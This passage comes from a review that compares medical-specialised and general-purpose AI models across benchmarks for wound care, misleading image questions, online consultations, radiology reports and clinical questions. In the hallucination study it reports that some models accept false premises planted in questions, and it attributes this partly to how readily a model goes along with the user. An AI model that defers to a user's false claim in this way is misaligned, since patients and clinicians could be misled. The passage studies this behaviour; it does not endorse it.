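The graders counted any hedged or conditional answer as wrong. According to Xue and colleagues, Claude lost many points this way although it often identified the right treatment, and MedGemma 27B often failed to give a direct answer. MedGemma 27B also scored lower than a system would by guessing, which suggests the same problem. At least five of the twelve questions need only a "yes" or "no", and two more have three possible answers, so a system that guessed on those seven and got the rest wrong would average about 26%.

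The test included only 20 wounds, so chance could explain Gemma 3's eight-point lead over MedGemma 4B. Its 16-point lead over MedGemma 27B is harder to attribute to chance, although the results table doesn't give Gemma 3's size. These results suggest that MedGemma 27B was less useful here, but they don't show that medical training made it worse at seeing wounds.

The second study, *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, 2026), tested ten models on 1,000 questions about CT, MRI, chest X-rays, heart traces and pathology slides. A quarter of the questions were ordinary. The rest were designed to mislead the model with an image of the wrong kind, a false assumption hidden in the question or an explicit false claim.

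| Type of question | MedGemma 4B | Qwen3-VL 4B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.2% | 64.8% | 51.2% |
| Wrong kind of image | 52.4% | 97.6% | 86.0% |
| Hidden false assumption | 2.4% | 74.8% | 70.0% |
| Explicit false claim | 2.0% | 19.6% | 21.2% |
| All questions | 27.0% | 64.2% | 57.1% |

About nine tenths of the gap between the two small models comes from the misleading questions. Cao and Peng suggest that medical fine-tuning creates an illusion of progress, because a model may gain knowledge but lose its resistance to misleading questions. Their data can't show this for MedGemma, because they did not test Gemma 3, which might have failed the same questions. MedGemma 27B also detected most of the false assumptions despite its medical training, so model size seems to matter a great deal.

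MedHallu, which tests whether a model can tell a correct written answer from a plausible false one, gives the opposite result. Sellergren and colleagues cite an outside evaluation in which MedGemma 4B scored 0.50 on its hard questions and Gemma 3 4B only 0.09. Medical knowledge directly helps a model recognise a false answer when asked to look for one, but objecting to a false assumption unprompted also depends on how readily the model goes along with the user.

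Both sets of findings can therefore be true. MedGemma learned to interpret the kinds of image in its training data, and it improved most on tests that require a label or a choice between options. The wound study and the misleading questions also require a model to follow instructions closely, commit to a decision or contradict the user. Sellergren and colleagues report only minor losses on general benchmarks, but those mostly test knowledge and might not reveal a decline in these abilities.

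Medical training need not cause such a decline. In the formatting tests described earlier, ClinFusion's two versions followed the instructions 98.1% and 98.9% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.2. To find out how much of the apparent harm is real, researchers could run Gemma 3 on the misleading questions, and run MedGemma on the wound questions with an automatic step to extract its intended answers.

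### Online consultations

In the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, a system reads a real online consultation, including the patient's photographs and test results, and writes the doctor's next message. The researchers score the message against the criteria described earlier. They add the weights of the good criteria it meets, subtract the weights of the bad criteria it meets, and divide the result by the total weight of all the good criteria. If the good criteria are worth 40 points in all, a message that earns 30 points and loses 10 scores 50%.

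The researchers tested 19 models. The leading frontier models came first, followed by general-purpose open models and then medical models. No model beat the doctors' original messages on the full set of cases. On a sample of 200 cases, other doctors also wrote replies with plenty of time and access to reference works:

| Author of the reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with extra time | 60.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.7% |
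| Original doctors | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 41.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% |

On the full set, Claude Opus 4.7 met more of the criteria for good responses than the original doctors did. It scored lower overall because it also met more of the criteria for bad responses, which cover unsafe advice and unsupported claims. Models trailed doctors most in taking a history, where the doctors scored about 70% and every model scored below 50%, often because the right response was to ask for more information instead of answering.

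The medical models' last place is weak evidence against specialisation, because most of them can't accept images and the researchers chose cases in which the images mattered. Images raised the frontier models' scores by 14 to 20 points, but raised the scores of the few medical models that could use them by less than six.

Claude Opus 4.7's lead over the other models is also open to question, because Claude drafted and revised the scoring criteria, which could favour the points it tends to make. Zhou and colleagues checked the scoring by comparing three LLM judges and a panel of physicians, who mostly agreed. However, they all graded Claude's replies using the same criteria, so this check can't show whether the criteria favour Claude. Rescoring every system on a few hundred cases, with criteria drafted by a different model, would answer that question.

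Scores here also depend on style. The hospital's website limits the length of doctors' messages, and the criteria include a length limit for each case. The limit makes sense for a product that will run on that website, but a model that writes long answers may lose points for reasons unrelated to its medical judgement.

### Written reports

Yuan and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of a recent frontier model with specialised ones on written reports. They drew 300 cases at random from their benchmarks, split equally between chest X-rays, chest CT and abdominal CT. For each case, six radiologists looked at the images and ranked four anonymous reports for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. ClinFusion with tools came first, ahead of ClinFusion alone, and both ranked above Gemini 3 Flash and Hulu-Med.

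The radiologists agreed fairly well with one another (coefficient of concordance 0.67, on a scale from 0 to 1), but their ranking may partly reflect a preference for familiar style, as in the reader studies discussed earlier. The comparison also did not include Google's more capable Pro models.

When the researchers scored findings instead, the best-scoring system depended on the part of the body. On chest CT, ClinFusion-32B had an F1 score of 23.9, compared with 20.2 for Gemini 3 Flash and 14.1 for GPT-5.2. On abdominal CT, Gemini led by 23.4 to 16.1. All these scores are low, and even the best system missed or misreported a large share of the findings in the reference.

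The report scores of Hu and colleagues are harder to interpret because they rely on older metrics. Across three sets of chest X-ray reports, Sage-Med's average ROUGE-L score was 37.1 and GPT-6.2 Sol's was 35.1, a small difference on a metric that measures shared wording. On private CT reports about lung cancer, Sage-Med scored 66.5 on RaTEScore, compared with 64.3 for GPT-5.4 and 58.8 for GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's newer model is unlikely to read these scans so much worse than its predecessor, so the metric may have penalised a change in how the model writes.

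### Generated reports against a normal template

A more demanding test is whether generated reports are better than a template that describes a normal scan and is written without looking at the patient's images. Corbière and colleagues made one template for each dataset and submitted it for every patient. They then used RadMatch to count significant errors in the template and in reports by 10 chest X-ray models and 13 CT models. They ranked only medical models and did not test general-purpose frontier models.

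| Dataset | Errors in the template | Errors in the best model's reports |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (hospital chest X-rays) | 2.53 | 2.08 |
| IU-Xray (mostly normal chest X-rays) | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| CT-RATE (chest CT) | 2.11 | 1.67 |
| Merlin-CT (abdominal CT) | 5.34 | About the same |

Models designed specifically for chest X-rays did best on those images. On MIMIC-CXR, CheXagent-2 came first, and MAIRA-2 was also among the three models that beat the template. Across all three chest X-ray datasets, however, models left significantly fewer errors than the template in only 6 of 30 model-dataset pairs.

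On CT, 38 of 41 runs were significantly worse than the template, by up to 3.2 errors per report. The only two runs that beat it were by NV-Reason-CT and nnFoundationViT, both on CT-RATE. On Merlin-CT, nnFoundationViT was level with the template.

The template reports no abnormalities, so a model outperforms it only by adding more correct significant findings than false ones. The CT models correctly reported at most 38% of the significant findings in the references and added between 0.4 and 3.2 unsupported ones per report.

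Some of the unsupported findings had little to do with the image. CT-CHAT's reports mentioned a partly collapsed lung for 57% of patients whose reference report included one and 49% of those whose reference report did not. Merlin's reports mentioned a previous hysterectomy in 84% of one set of abdominal scans, and for 86% of patients whose reference report described a prostate.

Because reference reports omit some findings, Corbière and colleagues calculated how many of the "unsupported" findings would have to be correct to change the result. On two of the CT datasets, even the run with the best chance would tie with the template only if 43% to 69% of its unsupported findings were not counted as errors. Omissions in the reference reports are unlikely to account for that many.

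A more serious limitation of the error count is that it treats a missed finding and a false one alike if both are significant. A report that detects a tumour and adds two false findings counts as worse than a template that misses the tumour, although a doctor would probably prefer the first. The audit shows that most CT models would give a radiologist more to correct than a template would, but a study of reading times and missed diagnoses would be needed to establish whether their reports are clinically less useful.

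These results don't show whether a frontier model would beat the template on CT, but Gemini 3 Flash's low F1 scores in the ClinFusion comparison suggest that it wouldn't do so easily. RadMatch and its templates are available to other researchers, so adding current frontier models to the audit would be a straightforward next step.

### Clinical reference tools against frontier models

The best-known study in which general-purpose models beat specialised tools used no images. Its first version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools that answer doctors' written questions by searching medical sources. *Nature Medicine* published the revised version on 12 June 2026, according to Darwin Research's *Study finds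 general-purpose LLMs perform better than specialized clinical AI tools* (2026). The revised version tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 instead.

The published study has three stages, and the frontier models performed better in all of them. The first used 500 exam questions from MedQA. The second used HealthBench, in which a system continues a realistic conversation about health and a judge grades the reply against a list of criteria. The third used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, typed into a secure version of GPT while caring for patients.

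Twelve US physicians graded the answers in the third stage without knowing which system had written them. They rated correctness, completeness, safety and clarity from 1 to 4:

| System | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All twelve physicians rated the frontier models above the clinical tools. The differences within the top three and within the bottom three were not statistically significant.

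The researchers added the physicians' ratings because of the peer reviewers, whose reports the journal released in a *Peer Review File*. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had made HealthBench, the only judge (GPT-4.1) and one of the leading competitors. The reviewer also noted that the models might have been trained on the public questions, and that the researchers had used the clinical tools through a browser but the frontier models through an API. Hidden instructions and length limits in the browser versions could affect the answers.

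The researchers responded by adding the clinicians' questions, which no model could have seen, and the blinded ratings. They also replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They could not remove the difference between browser and API access because the clinical tools don't offer an API.

The reviewer accepted much of this but noted that the three judges were also competitors. The HealthBench results should therefore only supplement the physicians' ratings. The reviewer also asked whether the researchers could match the length and format of the answers, and criticised them for not comparing cost, speed or citation quality. Citation quality matters a great deal in a tool that doctors use to look up evidence.

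The physicians' ratings are also inconclusive. The questions came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a general chatbot, and they may ask a reference tool different questions. A low average score for clarity, 2.84, also reduced OpenEvidence's overall rating. If that rating is a plain average of the four scales, OpenEvidence averaged 3.37 on the other three. The physicians did not find significantly more harmful content or invented facts in any one system's answers.

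Google AI Overview, the summary that appears above Google's search results, is not a medical product, but its rating was close to those of the two clinical tools. All three summarise search results, so their lower ratings may have more to do with this format than with medical specialisation.

Frontier models do not win every text comparison either. A second reviewer mentioned NOHARM, a benchmark focused on the safety of medical advice, where a specialised model narrowly beat the best general-purpose one. Spichak reports that the *Nature Medicine* study caused heated debate. Still, its main result, that physicians preferred the frontier models' written answers to these 100 questions, is fairly solid within that narrow scope.

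### Why the text result doesn't carry over to images

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI specialise in finding and summarising medical literature, whereas a specialised imaging model is trained on millions of expert-labelled scans or slides. Evidence that specialising in medical literature adds little to a frontier model is therefore almost no help in judging how much specialised imaging training adds.

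Choosing between MedGemma and Gemini 2.5 Pro by text scores alone would have meant picking the weaker model for reading pathology slides. The text version of MedGemma 27B scored about eight points below Gemini on MedQA, but the multimodal version scored 29 points above Gemini on the pathology images in the table above.

Frontier models have trained on a great deal of medical text from the web, but hospitals keep most of their scans private. Hu and colleagues tested 68 multimodal models, which averaged 68.9% on text questions and 44.6% on image questions. Specialised training has more room to help with images than with text, although GPT-6.2 Sol's result on locating targets shows that a frontier model can also improve greatly on a visual task.

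### Results by task

The table lists the leading system in each comparison. A lead applies only to the systems that took part.

| Task | Leading system | Type of reference | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad image questions | Sage-Med, narrowly ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol | Published answers | Medical models may know the datasets |
| College-level questions with figures | GPT-6.2 Sol | Published answers | Knowledge may matter more than the image |
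| Locating targets in a series of images | GPT-6.2 Sol | Reference boxes | Only one benchmark |
| Private hospital tasks | Sage-Med | Hospitals' labels and boxes | Two tasks supply most of the lead |
| X-rays, slides and retina photographs, same base model | MedGemma, ahead of Gemma 3 | Expert labels | Gains are much smaller on unfamiliar questions |
| Decisions about wounds | ChatGPT | Panel of wound specialists | 20 wounds, and hedged answers counted as wrong |
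| Misleading questions about images | Qwen3-VL 8B, a general-purpose model | Edited questions from public datasets | Gemma 3 did not take part |
| Online consultations | Claude Opus 4.7, but behind doctors on the full set | Criteria approved by physicians | Claude drafted the criteria |
| Reports ranked by radiologists | ClinFusion with tools | Blind ranking with the images in view | Familiar style, and no top frontier model |
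| Chest X-ray reports | Models built for chest X-rays | Original reports | No frontier models |
| CT reports | Normal template, in most runs | Original reports | Misses and false findings count equally |
| Clinicians' written questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Blind ratings by 12 physicians | Questions came from users of a general chatbot |
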